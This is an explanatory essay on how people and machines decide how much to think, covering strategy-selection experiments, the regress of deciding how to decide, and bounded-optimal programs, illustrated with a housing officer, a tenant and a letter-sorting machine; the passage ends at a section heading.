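The housing association can test two rules on past lettings to find out which does better overall, but an officer still has to decide how to handle each applicant. She could weigh every fact about every vacant flat, or offer the first one that has enough bedrooms and an affordable rent. Psychologists have proposed that people choose between such strategies by comparing accuracy with effort, by repeating whatever has worked, or by learning to predict which strategy suits which problem.

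### Weighing accuracy against effort

Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell suggested in 1978 that people choose a strategy by explicitly comparing its advantages and disadvantages. Suppose the officer can find an applicant a flat worth 65 on average in eight minutes with her full calculation, or one worth 60 in one minute with her simple rule.

| | Value of the flat | Minutes | Net value if a minute costs 1 | Net value if a minute costs 0.5 |
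|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 65 | 8 | 57 | 61 |
| Simple rule | 60 | 1 | 59 | 59.5 |

If a minute costs 1, the rule is worth 59 and the calculation 57. On a quiet day, when a minute costs half as much, the calculation is worth 61 and the rule 59.5. The two are equal when a minute costs 5/7, or about 0.71. Doubling the stakes has the same effect on the choice as halving the cost of time, because the calculation would then be worth 130 − 8 = 122 and the rule 120 − 1 = 119.

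John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson spent years running experiments to test whether people make this trade-off, and collected the results in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes the best-known of these experiments, from 1988. Participants chose between gambles whose pay-offs stayed covered until they clicked on them, so the researchers could record what each person looked at. Each gamble had four possible outcomes with known probabilities. Someone who calculates expected values divides their time about equally between the four outcomes, and so spends about 25 percent on the most likely one. Someone using a frugal heuristic may spend all their time on that outcome.

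People concentrated more on the most likely outcome when a problem had a 15-second time limit, and also when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The different kinds of problem came in random order and nobody learned how their choices had turned out, so people must have been adjusting to each problem as they saw it.

Effort is hard to measure, and the usual method is to count elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two. Lieder and Griffiths give such a count for take-the-best. By this count, take-the-best needs 9 steps for the tenant's three noise cues, almost as many as the 10 for a full weighted sum, because she has to read and compare the validities to find the best cue. If both flats faced a courtyard, she would have to search again for the next cue, and take-the-best would need 15 steps, compared with 8 for the weighted sum. Take-the-best saves her much effort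 only if she already knows the order of the cues, in which case she can decide in two steps.

Comparing strategies takes effort too. Fully analyzing their advantages and disadvantages would usually take much longer than using the most accurate one, so researchers looked for simpler ways to choose among them.

### Repeating what has worked

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed one in 2006. In their model, each strategy has a strength *q*, and the chance that a person uses strategy *s* is its share of the total:

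$$P(s) = \frac{q(s)}{\sum_j q(j)}$$

People choose each strategy in proportion to its strength, which grows by whatever the strategy earns, so they don't have to estimate costs or benefits in advance. Someone who starts with a strength of 30 for weighing everything and 20 for take-the-best will use take-the-best 40 percent of the time. If take-the-best then earns 25 while the other strategy earns nothing, its share rises to 45/75, or 60 percent.

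In Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, people made 168 choices between pairs of investments, each rated on five attributes, and learned the result after each choice. For one group, the most valid attribute that differed between the two investments always favored the better one, so take-the-best always chose correctly. The other group had to weigh the attributes together to find the better investment. Over time, the first group's choices matched those of take-the-best more often, and the second group's matched them less often.

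All the problems in each group called for the same strategy, but the officer's cases are more varied. Suppose two thirds of her applicants are single people, whom almost any small flat suits, and one third are large families. With a minute costing 1, the net values are:

| | Single people | Large families | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 70 − 8 = 62 | 55 − 8 = 47 | 57 |
| Simple rule | 70 − 1 = 69 | 40 − 1 = 39 | 59 |
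| Rule for single people, calculation for families | 69 | 47 | 61.7 |

An officer who learns only from averages will come to favour the rule, and the families will get worse flats than they could have had. To do better, she has to notice that family size matters.

### Predicting how a strategy will do

Lieder and Griffiths built their model around this point. A person notices some features *f* of a problem, such as the number of options or the size of the stakes, and uses them to predict what each strategy *s* will earn and how long it will take:

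$$\text{value}(s) \approx \underbrace{\sum_k a_{k,s}\,f_k}_{\text{predicted pay-off}} \;-\; \gamma\underbrace{\sum_k b_{k,s}\,f_k}_{\text{predicted time}}$$

The person learns the weights *a* and *b* from experience with that strategy. The cost of time, *γ*, is the rate at which they have been earning rewards, since that is what they give up by thinking for longer. The result estimates the value of computation for a whole strategy at once. After each problem, the person updates the weights and *γ*.

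The model draws the weights at random from the range that fits the officer's experience so far. For a strategy she has rarely used, that range is wide, so the strategy will sometimes rank first and get another trial. If she always picked the strategy with the highest estimate, she would never return to the calculation after trying it on only two families and getting bad results both times by chance. Once the weights are known, predicting takes only a few multiplications and additions, which Lieder and Griffiths think a brain could do in a fraction of a second.

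They tested the model against others, including Rieskamp and Otto's, in four experiments. In the first, 100 people practised two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort runs back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Each step of merge sort takes longer, but it needs far fewer steps when a long list is nearly in reverse order. Participants then said which method they would use for each of 18 new lists, knowing they would have to sort one of the lists with the method they had chosen for it.

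Participants chose merge sort for 82 percent of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was faster, and for fewer than a third of the others. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so anyone relying on averages would have chosen it for the reversed lists too. 83 percent of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when it wasn't. The model did so in 71 percent of simulations. The best rival model did so in 59 percent, and only after the researchers had given it categories designed for this experiment.

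In the second experiment, studying the gambles wasted time. A quarter of the problems paid about 1,000 points whichever gamble people took, so the best policy was to choose at random in these and skip the rest. Even problems with pay-offs from −1,000 to 1,000 weren't worth studying, because people could earn more by moving on to the next problem that paid about 1,000. Between the first and last four-minute blocks, the share of problems in which people looked at any pay-off fell from 37 to 19 percent. Their earnings per second rose, and their earnings per decision stayed about the same.

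In the third, low-stakes games became the only way to win points, and 144 people learned to study them more, uncovering 6.4 pay-offs per game by the end instead of 5.0. Their average loss fell from 2.0 to 1.2 points per second. Lieder and Griffiths attribute this to better decisions, but most of the other games lost points whatever people chose, so playing more slowly would also have helped. People slowed from 12.9 to 8.3 decisions a minute, which alone would have cut the loss to about 1.3 points per second. The gain per low-stakes game rose from 1.9 to 2.4 points, which is better evidence that they learned to choose well.

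The fourth experiment resembles the officer's problem. In each of 100 rounds, people lent money to one of two companies. Take-the-best and the weighted sum always disagreed, and each was right half the time, so using either throughout would have scored 50 percent. People's choices matched the right strategy's in 76 percent of rounds, rising from 70 percent in the first ten to 80 percent in the last ten. The rival models stayed at chance. But 73 percent of people were right in the first round, before they had any feedback. They may already have had the skill, or used a single method that works on both kinds of problem. Lieder and Griffiths accept that this experiment isn't conclusive.

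The older model fits Rieskamp and Otto's own data better, with less than half the squared error. That is reasonable, because features can't help when every problem calls for the same strategy. Lieder and Griffiths also simulated how children move from counting on their fingers to remembering sums. Their model reproduced the main stages about as well as a competing model designed for arithmetic. When they stopped their model from randomly trying less-used strategies, the simulated children never adopted the quicker ways of counting.

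The model assumes that someone has already supplied the list of strategies and the features. An officer who records only applicants' names and incomes can't learn from her records that large families need more thought.

### Strategies derived by computer

Psychologists usually find heuristics by watching people and thinking about what might work. Researchers can instead use a computer to derive the best strategy for a given problem, then check whether people use it. To derive it, they treat each look at a pay-off as one step in a metalevel decision process, the framework Hay and colleagues used for deciding when to stop thinking.

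*An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017) tried this on covered gambles like those used in 1988. The resulting strategies included three that were already known: take-the-best, the full weighted sum and random choice. Another, which nobody had reported, combines take-the-best with satisficing. The chooser looks only at the most likely outcome, goes through the gambles one by one, and stops at the first pay-off that is high enough. When pay-offs ran from 1 to 25 cents, the threshold was about 15 cents.

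The researchers then gave 200 people 20 games each. Take-the-best accounted for 1,012 of the 4,000 games and the new strategy for 412, mostly when the stakes were low, as predicted. The criterion for the new strategy was lenient. A game counted if the person looked at between one and six of the seven pay-offs for the most likely outcome and nothing else, even if the last one was poor, so some of these people may just have lost patience. The stakes also affected the number of pay-offs people looked at much less than predicted. The computer looked at almost 20 more when the stakes were high than when they were low, but people looked at only 3.4 more.

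In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger study, with 2,368 people and 50 versions of the task. The versions differed in the stakes, how unequal the probabilities were, and the fee for each look, which ranged from 0 to 8 points. They derived the strategies using Callaway and colleagues' earlier learned estimate of the value of computation, and counted the new strategy as used only if the last pay-off seen was the highest.

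The higher the fee, the less picky a satisficer should be. Suppose the most likely outcome has a probability of 0.9 and pay-offs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 75, as in the low-stakes versions. Someone who looks only at that outcome can use Weitzman's search formula to decide when to stop. With a fee of 1 point, they should stop at the first pay-off above about 134. This threshold drops to 88 with a fee of 4 and to 61 with a fee of 8.

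People used the same strategies as the computer and mostly adjusted them in the same direction. They relied on take-the-best more when one outcome was much likelier than the others, looked at more when the stakes rose, and looked at less when the fee did. Even so, they earned only 57 percent as many points. Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall among four causes:

| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
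|---|---|
| Using the wrong strategy for the problem | 63.0% |
| Costs of looking beyond the fee, such as effort | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
| Not taking the best gamble, given what they had seen | 6.8% |

Most of people's losses therefore came from the meta-choice. More than half of the loss from the meta-choice came from gambling without looking at anything when looking would have been worth the fee. The peer-reviewed version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), likewise concludes that people generally use their limited resources well but don't always fit their strategy to the problem.

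### Are the costs fitted afterwards?

The obvious objection to this research is that an analyst can make almost any lazy choice look rational by assuming that the time spent thinking is valuable enough. If the officer always uses her simple rule, the analyst can say that a minute must be worth more than 0.71 to her, which makes the rule optimal, and if she starts calculating, that it must be worth less. The analyst infers both values from her behaviour, so neither adds any information to it.

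The 2017 gambling study is open to this objection. Lieder and colleagues set the cost of a click at 3 cents because that roughly matched how much their participants looked at, and they list this as a limitation. Because this choice fits the average amount of looking, the study can only test predictions about how people's behaviour changes between conditions and which strategies they use.

Charging a known fee is a good reply. In the 2022 study, the researchers set the fee before anyone played, so the computer's strategies didn't depend on what people did. The theory could have failed in any of the 50 versions, and it did fail for the total number of points. The old problem of fitting costs to behavior remains in one row of the table, where Krueger and colleagues estimated the costs beyond the fee by choosing whatever extra cost made the computer look at as little as people did. They point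 out that people may instead be looking at less than they should.

That extra cost explains less than a quarter of the shortfall, though. I would trust these studies on how people adapt, because they test that directly with fees, but much less on whether a particular person's reluctance to think is rational.

### Teaching people better strategies

If people lose most through their choice of strategy, teaching them a better one should help. Earlier courses taught logic, probability and expected-utility theory. In *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder (2018) argues that these courses had limited benefits because applying the principles to everyday problems takes far more computation than people can manage. He proposes teaching heuristics that a computer has derived for people with limited time and memory.

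He built a computer tutor that gives people feedback on how they plan as well as on how their plans turn out. This matters because a careless plan can succeed by luck, and a learner who sees only the result will then repeat it. People who practised with the tutor improved their planning strategies significantly more than those who practised without feedback. In follow-up experiments, the benefit lasted and carried over to harder problems in new, more complex environments.

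Teaching is a prescriptive use of the research, so it succeeds if people can learn a derived strategy and do better with it, even if nobody used it before. Lieder's results show this for planning tasks in an experiment. They don't show that the officer would house families better after such a course, because a computer can derive the best strategy only for a fully specified problem, and nobody has fully specified the problem she faces in her job.

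Lieder also tried changing the task to suit the strategies people already have. One of his tools turns a to-do list into a game, with rewards designed to help people overcome procrastination and finish on time. The association could similarly put the number of bedrooms at the top of each flat's record, so that an officer who reads only the first line sees the most important fact.

### Rules, routines and delegation

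People can also arrange matters so that they rarely face the choice. *Second-Order Decisions* (1999), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, compares policies for avoiding ordinary decisions by how much thinking they require beforehand and how much they leave for the moment of choice.

| Policy | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Never offer a flat that costs over a third of the applicant's income | Many similar cases, or a need to treat people alike |
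| Routine | View flats on Saturday mornings | Frequent choices with low stakes |
| Delegation | Let a specialist place large families | Someone trustworthy knows more or has more time |
| Small steps | Take a short let before a long one | The future is unclear and the step is easy to reverse |
| Picking | Toss a coin between two equal flats | The difference isn't worth finding out |

A rule requires most of the thinking in advance, so it is worth writing only if it will apply to enough cases. Suppose the association spends 100 minutes writing the officer's simple rule, and each minute counts as a loss of 1. If the rule then gains 2 per applicant over the full calculation, it breaks even after 50 applicants. The tenant is choosing only one flat, so a rule that takes this long to write is no use to them. Rules also handle unusual cases badly. A *presumption*, which is a rule that gives way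 for a strong enough reason, handles them better but leaves more to decide each time.

The officer can also delegate the calculation. Suppose a specialist can do the full calculation for a large family in four minutes instead of eight. The family still gets a flat worth 55, and the net value rises from 47 to 51. But if the association judges the specialist by how quickly she fills flats, she may choose less carefully. Once the average value of her flats falls below 51, the net value falls below 47, and the officer would do better to handle the families herself.

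### Signs of the wrong strategy

One bad result is weak evidence against a strategy, since a good strategy sometimes leads to a poor choice, as it did for the hotel guest. The officer can test her rule better by taking a random sample of the cases she settled with it and doing the full calculation for each. The calculation takes seven extra minutes and each minute is worth 1, so she should keep the rule if the calculation finds flats worth 5 more on average, and switch if it finds flats worth 10 more.

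The association should also split the results by type of case. The rule averages a respectable 60, but it scores 70 for single people and only 40 for families. If the association delegates the choice, it should check for patterns that serve the delegate, such as a specialist who keeps offering the flats that are hardest to let.

Too much effort can also be detected. If the full calculation picks the same flat as the rule in nearly every case, the officer spends seven minutes on it for very little benefit. A strategy can also become wrong because conditions change. If new software halves the time that both methods take, the calculation becomes the better choice on average, but an officer who has used the rule for years has no reason to notice. Repeating the sample check whenever the time required, the stakes or the mix of applicants changes would reveal this.

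## Stopping the regress of deciding how to decide

The officer can check her rule against a sample of cases, but she has to decide how large the sample should be and how often to take one. She could spend an afternoon on that question, and more time working out whether it deserves an afternoon. The regress problem is that deciding how to decide is itself a decision, which seems to require a further decision about how to make it.

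Savage came close to it in 1967 with his example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Anyone who followed his theory fully would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking quotes the passage in full.

Suppose the prize for naming the right digit is £10, and the computer time to find it costs £12. A person who follows the theory exactly loses £2, while someone who guesses has a one in ten chance of winning, worth £1. Metareasoning fixes this by treating the digit as uncertain until the person has worked it out. Computing the digit then raises the expected winnings from £1 to £10, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than £9. But the person now has to estimate the cost of the computation, which also takes thought.

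Thorstad describes the regress as a ladder of decision problems, each of which adds options that the one below left out. For the tenant, the first rungs look like this:

| Level | Question | Some of her options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Which flat should she take? | Flat A, flat B |
| 1 | How should she choose between them? | Sign now, study the city's accounts for an evening |
| 2 | How should she pick a way of choosing? | Follow her habit, work out what an evening would bring |
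| 3 | How should she decide whether to work that out? | Follow her habit, think back over past decisions |

Suppose an evening with the accounts gains her 5 units of value and loses her 3, for a net gain of 2. If she first works out whether the evening is worthwhile, and that loses her another 2, she has no net gain. Any further loss from adding level 3 leaves her worse off than if she had signed straight away. If she may not act at any level until she has settled the one above, she never signs.

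Most people stop after a level or two. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Han-Ti Lin takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop there. If the tenant stopped because she ran out of patience, that wouldn't show she was right to stop.

### One decision that contains every level

One way to stop the regress is to model every level of it. By the 1980s, some economists were explaining imperfect choices by assuming that people pick the best decision procedure once they account for the effort of deciding. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts from the obvious objection that if people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well takes effort, there is no reason to expect them to choose procedures perfectly.

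In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or an amount that depends on a 500-digit number in front of her. She gets nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can't tell by looking whether it is prime, so Lipman treats her as uncertain, even though one of the two possibilities is logically impossible. Thinking consists of ruling out such possibilities. As far as Lipman knows, Hacking's reply to Savage was the first discussion of this approach.

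If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the number is prime, the gamble is worth $150. Testing the number first would let her take the $100 in the bad case and the $200 in the good one, which is worth $175 on average. The test is therefore worth up to $25, and it belongs on her list of options. Lipman extends the list systematically:

1. He starts with the actions, *D*<sub>0</sub>, which here are taking the $100 and gambling. The person has some impression of how good each one is, and this depends on things she is uncertain about, *S*<sub>0</sub>.
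2. He adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as "test the number, then choose". Together with the plain actions, these make up *D*<sub>1</sub>.
3. The procedures bring new uncertainty, *S*<sub>1</sub>. She may not know how long the test takes or whether her calculator can handle 500 digits. Her impression of the original actions stays the same.
4. He adds procedures for reducing the new uncertainty too, such as buying a book of algorithms. This gives *D*<sub>2</sub>, which brings further uncertainty, and so on.

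If *D*(*S*) stands for all the procedures for learning about *S* and then acting, each level comes from the uncertainties below it:

$$D_{n+1} = D(S_0\times S_1\times\dots\times S_n)$$

Lipman wants to know whether this ever stops producing new options. That would require a *fixed point*, a set of options *D*\* that already includes every way of learning about the person's uncertainty *S*\* over those same options:

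$$D^* = D(S^*)$$

Collecting the options from levels 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't generally produce a set that contains every procedure for thinking about its own uncertainties. Consider a procedure that takes one step of thinking about *S*<sub>0</sub>, then one about *S*<sub>1</sub>, then one about *S*<sub>2</sub>, and so on forever. It isn't in *D*<sub>5</sub>, because it includes a step about *S*<sub>5</sub>, which arises only once the level-5 options are on the list. The same is true of every other numbered level, so the procedure isn't in the collection, even though every uncertainty it addresses is. A procedure with only two steps can be left out too. If the first step is a computation with infinitely many possible results, the person can follow each result with a step at a different level.

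Lipman therefore adds the missing procedures as a new level above all the numbered ones, then adds their uncertainties, and keeps adding levels in this way. This process eventually ends. A procedure that draws on ten uncertainties already appears one level above the highest of them. A procedure with infinitely many branches may not appear at any numbered level, but a sequence of levels can be so long that even infinitely many branches can't reach the top. The language in which the person thinks limits how many branches a procedure can have, so Lipman can choose a sequence too long for any of them. Every procedure then appears somewhere below the top, and there is nothing left to add.

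He also has to limit how many of her uncertainties a single computation can draw on. Otherwise, there would always be more possible computations than states to describe her uncertainty about them, and no list would be complete.

Real people and computers don't seem to need levels beyond the ordinary numbered sequence. By Lipman's theorems, that sequence is enough if each step of thinking has finitely many possible results and draws on at most a fixed, finite number of uncertainties, and if each procedure has some limit on its length. The sequence is still infinite, but every procedure then appears at a finite level.

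Thorstad doubts that such a limit has much to do with the problems that limited people face. Lipman's defence is that only the economist works through the sequence. The person takes whichever option seems best to her, including thinking more. On this account, it is rational for the tenant to stop thinking if signing now seems better to her than any further thought.

This shows that the economists are not being inconsistent, but it helps the tenant very little. Lipman takes her impressions as given, however wrong they are. A tenant who thinks that documents are always useless will sign at once, and one who thinks the answer is always on the next page will read all night, because that is what seems best to each of them. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the complete list, and no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

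Lipman admits that his model doesn't explain how people form impressions from the facts, and that small details, such as where an option is listed, can matter. Someone choosing from a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000, they may well miss it and use the first. So the tenant may gain more from a clearer layout of her information than from any argument about which level she is on.

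### When the next level overturns the last

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, is less hopeful. He asks whether the best choice at one level is still the best at the next, which also takes into account the resources used to make that choice.

Mongin first rejects an argument from Gilbert Ryle. In 1949, Ryle attacked the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. That planning would need intelligent planning of its own, and so on without end, and Ryle took this infinite regress to show that the view was absurd. Mongin replies that an infinite sequence isn't absurd in itself. A regress is harmless if the decision stays the same from some level on.

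To show that this can fail, Mongin simplifies a framework he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988. A firm's only input is labour, so its best output depends on the wage. Programmers work out that output and earn the same wage as everyone else. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement if it contains more distinct decisions. Suppose the best output is 100 when the wage is low and 60 when it is high.

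| Level | Best rule when wages are low | Best rule when wages are high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 100 if wages are low and 60 if they are high | The same |
| 2 | Always make 100 | Always make 60 |
| 3 | Always choose "always make 100" | Always choose "always make 60" |

The level-1 rule contains two decisions. When wages are low, "always make 100" leads to the same output and costs the firm less, so the firm prefers it at level 2. But the firm's level-2 plan is to use one constant rule for low wages and another for high wages, which again contains two decisions. The firm rejects that plan at level 3 for the same reason, and so on without end. Under Mongin's assumption, the regress stops only if the best level-1 rule is to make the same amount whatever the wage. Thorstad points out that a procedure that always leads to the same action, whatever the evidence, is usually irrational.

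The example is less damaging than it looks. If the constant rules all cost the same, the firm produces 100 when wages are low and 60 when they are high, at every level. Only the rule behind the output changes, so a manager who stopped at level 1 would waste only some programming costs. The assumption also makes a rule's cost depend on the variety within it, although the hard part is finding out that 100 is the right amount. Mongin says that his conclusions are sensitive to the assumptions, including the one that a single wage affects costs at every level. He claims only that optimizing is sometimes irrational, and calls this an argument, not an impossibility theorem.

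Trammell (2021) shows that the regress can still converge when people are unsure which decision rule is right, and therefore also unsure which rule to use for handling that doubt. The hierarchy then gives each of a finite set of acts a definite value in the limit, provided that differences between values are meaningful and some weak further conditions hold.

The two flats give a rough idea of how values can converge. Suppose the tenant thinks that expected utility and the max-min rule are equally likely to be right. Flat A is worth 60 under the first and 30 under the second, while flat B is worth 55 under both. She then applies the same two rules to the disagreement about flat A, and to any disagreement that remains:

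| Level | Flat A by averaging | Flat A by the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 33.75 | 30 |

The gap halves at each level, and the value of flat A approaches 30. The tenant doesn't need to know this to decide, because both rules favour flat B from level 2 on, and no later level can reverse this as long as each level's values stay between those of the level below. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, calls a restriction of this kind *natural boundedness*, meaning that no rule may value a risk above its best possible outcome or below its worst.

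The tenant has an excellent reason to stop here, because no higher level can change what she does. But flat B may still be the wrong choice, because a sequence can settle on an answer that she has good reason to doubt. In this case the cautious rule alone ends up determining the value of flat A, although she thought its rival equally likely to be right.

### Stopping at some level and acting

Jon Elster's solution, as Thorstad reports it, is to decide at some level to stop deliberating and act. Elster thinks people should do this by satisficing, and that doing so is fully rational. On this view, the tenant may stop because she has something good enough.

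Thorstad replies that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. Satisficing also needs an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the level, and people often deliberate about all of these. If the tenant asks which aspiration level is right, the regress starts again. She could set the level by habit, but then stopping is only as sensible as the habit, and satisficing gives her no way to judge whether the habit is a good one.

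Michael Resnik's textbook *Choices* (1987) offers another solution, which is to rely on policies. A policy is a standing answer to one kind of question. For instance, the tenant's policy might be to spend an evening on the documents before any commitment of a year or more, and to choose straight away otherwise.

Like the officer's rule, a policy spreads the burden of deciding over many cases. If the tenant loses 10 by adopting a policy for 20 such evenings, that is a loss of 0.5 per evening, which reduces the gain from 2 to 1.5.

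Adopting the policy was also a decision, but it doesn't restart the regress, because a policy can be worth following even if the person who follows it never chose it. She may have learned it from her parents or her employer, just as a designer may settle in advance how a machine will think. She does need a reason to keep it, and its results can provide one. After 20 evenings she can check how often the documents changed her mind. Stopping is then rational because of the policy's record in similar cases, and she can get that evidence without a further policy for choosing policies.

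This works badly for rare decisions such as signing a lease, because she has few past results to go on. She can widen the policy to cover other large commitments, or ask people who have rented more often, but either way she has to judge whether the results apply to her case.

Mongin describes a routine in which the firm optimizes up to some level and, above that, always accepts the rule from the level below, which guarantees that the routine stops. He uses it to answer the claim that every way of deciding faces the same endless regress, but concedes that such a routine may be grossly inefficient. The rule "sign for the first flat you see" stops just as reliably, so stopping is not in itself a reason to choose a routine.

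### What could justify the last step

Han-Ti Lin compares the regress of decisions with an older one about beliefs. If a belief needs another belief to justify it, that one needs a third, and so on. Philosophers have taken three main positions on the regress of beliefs, and each suggests a way to defend the tenant.

*Foundationalists* hold that the chain ends in a belief that needs no further belief to support it. For decisions, the chain would end in something the tenant doesn't have to choose. Thorstad's application of level separation, the view that each level has its own standard of success, fits this well. He argues that people face a level only if they have options there that they can take as rational agents. On many views, people face only the first few levels. At level 2, they may mostly respond to feelings that thinking produces, such as a sense of being unsure, without forming any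 beliefs about their own reasoning. It may be rational to do no twelfth-order deliberation, because any attempt would be too demanding and unreliable.

He adds that each level is a sound problem by itself, so nobody has to solve them all together. In the tenant's case, spending the evening is right at level 1 because it leaves her 2 ahead. At level 2, she is right not to work out whether to spend it, because doing so would use up that gain. She should therefore open the accounts. This is true even if she hasn't checked it, so stopping can be rational without a calculation to prove it. But she has to think to find these numbers, and level separation doesn't give her an easy way to estimate them.

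*Infinitists* accept an endless chain of reasons and say that nobody has to recite it. Lipman's ladder is similar, since all the levels exist but the person doesn't climb them. Mongin suggests that someone could get through infinitely many stages in a finite time if the stages got shorter quickly enough. If the first took a minute and each of the others took half as long as the one before, they would take two minutes in total. But brains and computers need some minimum time for each step, so this doesn't help the tenant.

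*Coherentists* say that beliefs can support one another without a first or last belief. Mongin proposes a coherence test for decisions. A principle is *reflectively coherent* if it gives people the same advice whether they apply it only to their circumstances or also to the way they used it. He compares following a principle that fails this test to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant.

This test is reasonable, and the rule "keep thinking only while the benefit outweighs the time and effort" should have to pass it. But passing doesn't show that a rule is good. "Never think about anything" also passes, because it rules out the thinking that would count against it. A tenant who followed that rule would be consistent but would probably end up in bad flats.

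Harris gives a different answer, "when forced, do your best", which starts from the fact that every decision is forced. Someone who sees a five-cent piece in the gutter must either decide now whether to pick it up or keep deliberating. Continuing to deliberate is also a choice, and the person makes it without having settled every question about how to choose.

This seems right, because thinking further is a choice that needs justifying, just as stopping is. The regress looks threatening when only stopping seems to need a justification. If the tenant spends another week on her method and loses flat A, she has chosen to spend that week. She acts on an unproven method whether she stops or continues, so the lack of a final proof is no objection to stopping. She still has to work out what counts as doing her best when she is unsure how useful more thinking would be.

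### A limit on what the next level can save

The tenant can answer that question well enough because less is at stake at each higher level of deciding how to decide. If she spent the evening on the accounts without first asking whether to, and it turned out to be useless, she would lose 3. So asking first can't save her more than 3, as long as the evening's thinking does no harm beyond that loss. Good proved that free information can't do harm on average, so this is a fair assumption for someone who handles the information correctly. Similarly, if she would lose 2 by asking, then asking whether to ask can't save her more than 2.

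Usually it saves much less. Suppose the evening is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, an average of 5. If she always goes ahead, she gains 2 on average. If she knew in advance which it would be, she would go ahead only in the good case and gain an average of 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5. Perfect knowledge would add only 1.5, so she shouldn't give up 2 to get it. A quick judgment that is right four times in five would add 0.5, so it is worth making if it takes 0.3.

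This leads to a rule that she can defend to a sceptical friend:

1. She spends at most a tenth of the cost of a piece of thinking on deciding whether to do it. For a three-hour evening, that is eighteen minutes.
2. She doesn't deliberate about how to use the eighteen minutes. They cost 0.3, so asking whether to spend them can't save her more than that.
3. When the time is up, she does what looks best, even if she is still unsure.
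4. She notes whether the thinking changed her choice, and reviews the rule when she has no decision waiting.

The tenth is a rough choice, but a poor fraction can't do much harm. Even if she added levels forever, spending a tenth as much on each level as on the one below, the levels above the evening itself would add up to only 0.33. With a fifth instead of a tenth, they would add up to 0.75. A larger share is sensible when she has little idea whether the thinking will help, and a smaller one when she has been through many similar cases.

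She has to count everything she might lose by thinking. If another applicant could take flat A while she reads, she may lose far more than 3 by spending the evening reading, so she should take more care in deciding whether to do it. If she tends to become more confused the longer she reads, the limit doesn't hold, since the evening could leave her with a worse choice as well as less time.

The limit is also looser when she has to choose between several ways of thinking. The officer could run both her simple rule and her full calculation for an applicant and use whichever flat is better. Running both takes nine minutes, so choosing between them can save her up to nine minutes' worth for each applicant. Across 500 applicants, that could be up to 4,500 minutes' worth, which easily justifies an afternoon spent on the choice of method. The tenant's 0.3 comes to only 6 over 20 evenings, so she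 can review her rule in a spare half hour and otherwise leave it alone.

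## Machines that choose how much to compute

The officer and the tenant have to decide for themselves how much to think, but a designer can settle this for a machine before anyone switches it on. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, worked out what the designer should aim for. They call a machine *bounded-optimal* if it runs the best program that its hardware can run in its environment. A program for tournament chess shows how this differs from three older standards:

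| Standard | What has to be the best possible | Problem for a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action at every instant | Choosing a move takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The action it eventually returns | It may take 10⁵⁰ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | The thinking before each action | Finding the best way to think also takes time |
| Bounded optimality | The program as a whole | Somebody has to find the program |

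Nobody can build a chess program that meets the first standard, and a program that meets the second would lose on time. Metalevel rationality, the aim of metareasoning, has the same problem one level up. Some program always meets the fourth standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournaments. In symbols, if *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M* in the environments **E** that it may face, the designer wants

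$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \,\in\, \text{programs for } M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

This moves the choice of decision method from the machine to its designer. Only the program's results matter, whether it reasons about its own thinking or follows a fixed routine.

### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a simple case, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and drops letters into bins. It has several methods of reading a postcode, some quick and rough, others slow and accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best reading it has finished. If it hasn't finished any, it rejects the letter.

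If the time between letters is known and fixed, the best program runs only the most accurate reader that can finish in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second of reading, the best program runs only the reader with the highest accuracy minus its time penalty. If letters arrive at unpredictable times, the best program may run several readers in turn.

Suppose a quick reader takes 1 second and is right 60 percent of the time, and a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90 percent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

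| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick reader only | 54% |
| Slow reader only | 45% |
| Quick reader, then slow reader | 66% |

With both readers, the machine rejects the 10 percent of letters that have less than a second. It relies on the quick reader for the 50 percent that have between 1 and 6 seconds, and on the slow reader for the remaining 40 percent. It never estimates whether a particular letter is worth reading for longer, because the designer did that reasoning in advance.

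Russell and Subramanian ran a simulation with 40 possible readers. When six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single reader, with no extra hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. The 7 percent figure assumes a particular curve for how accuracy improves with reading time, so a real sorting office might gain more or less.

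### One program for any deadline

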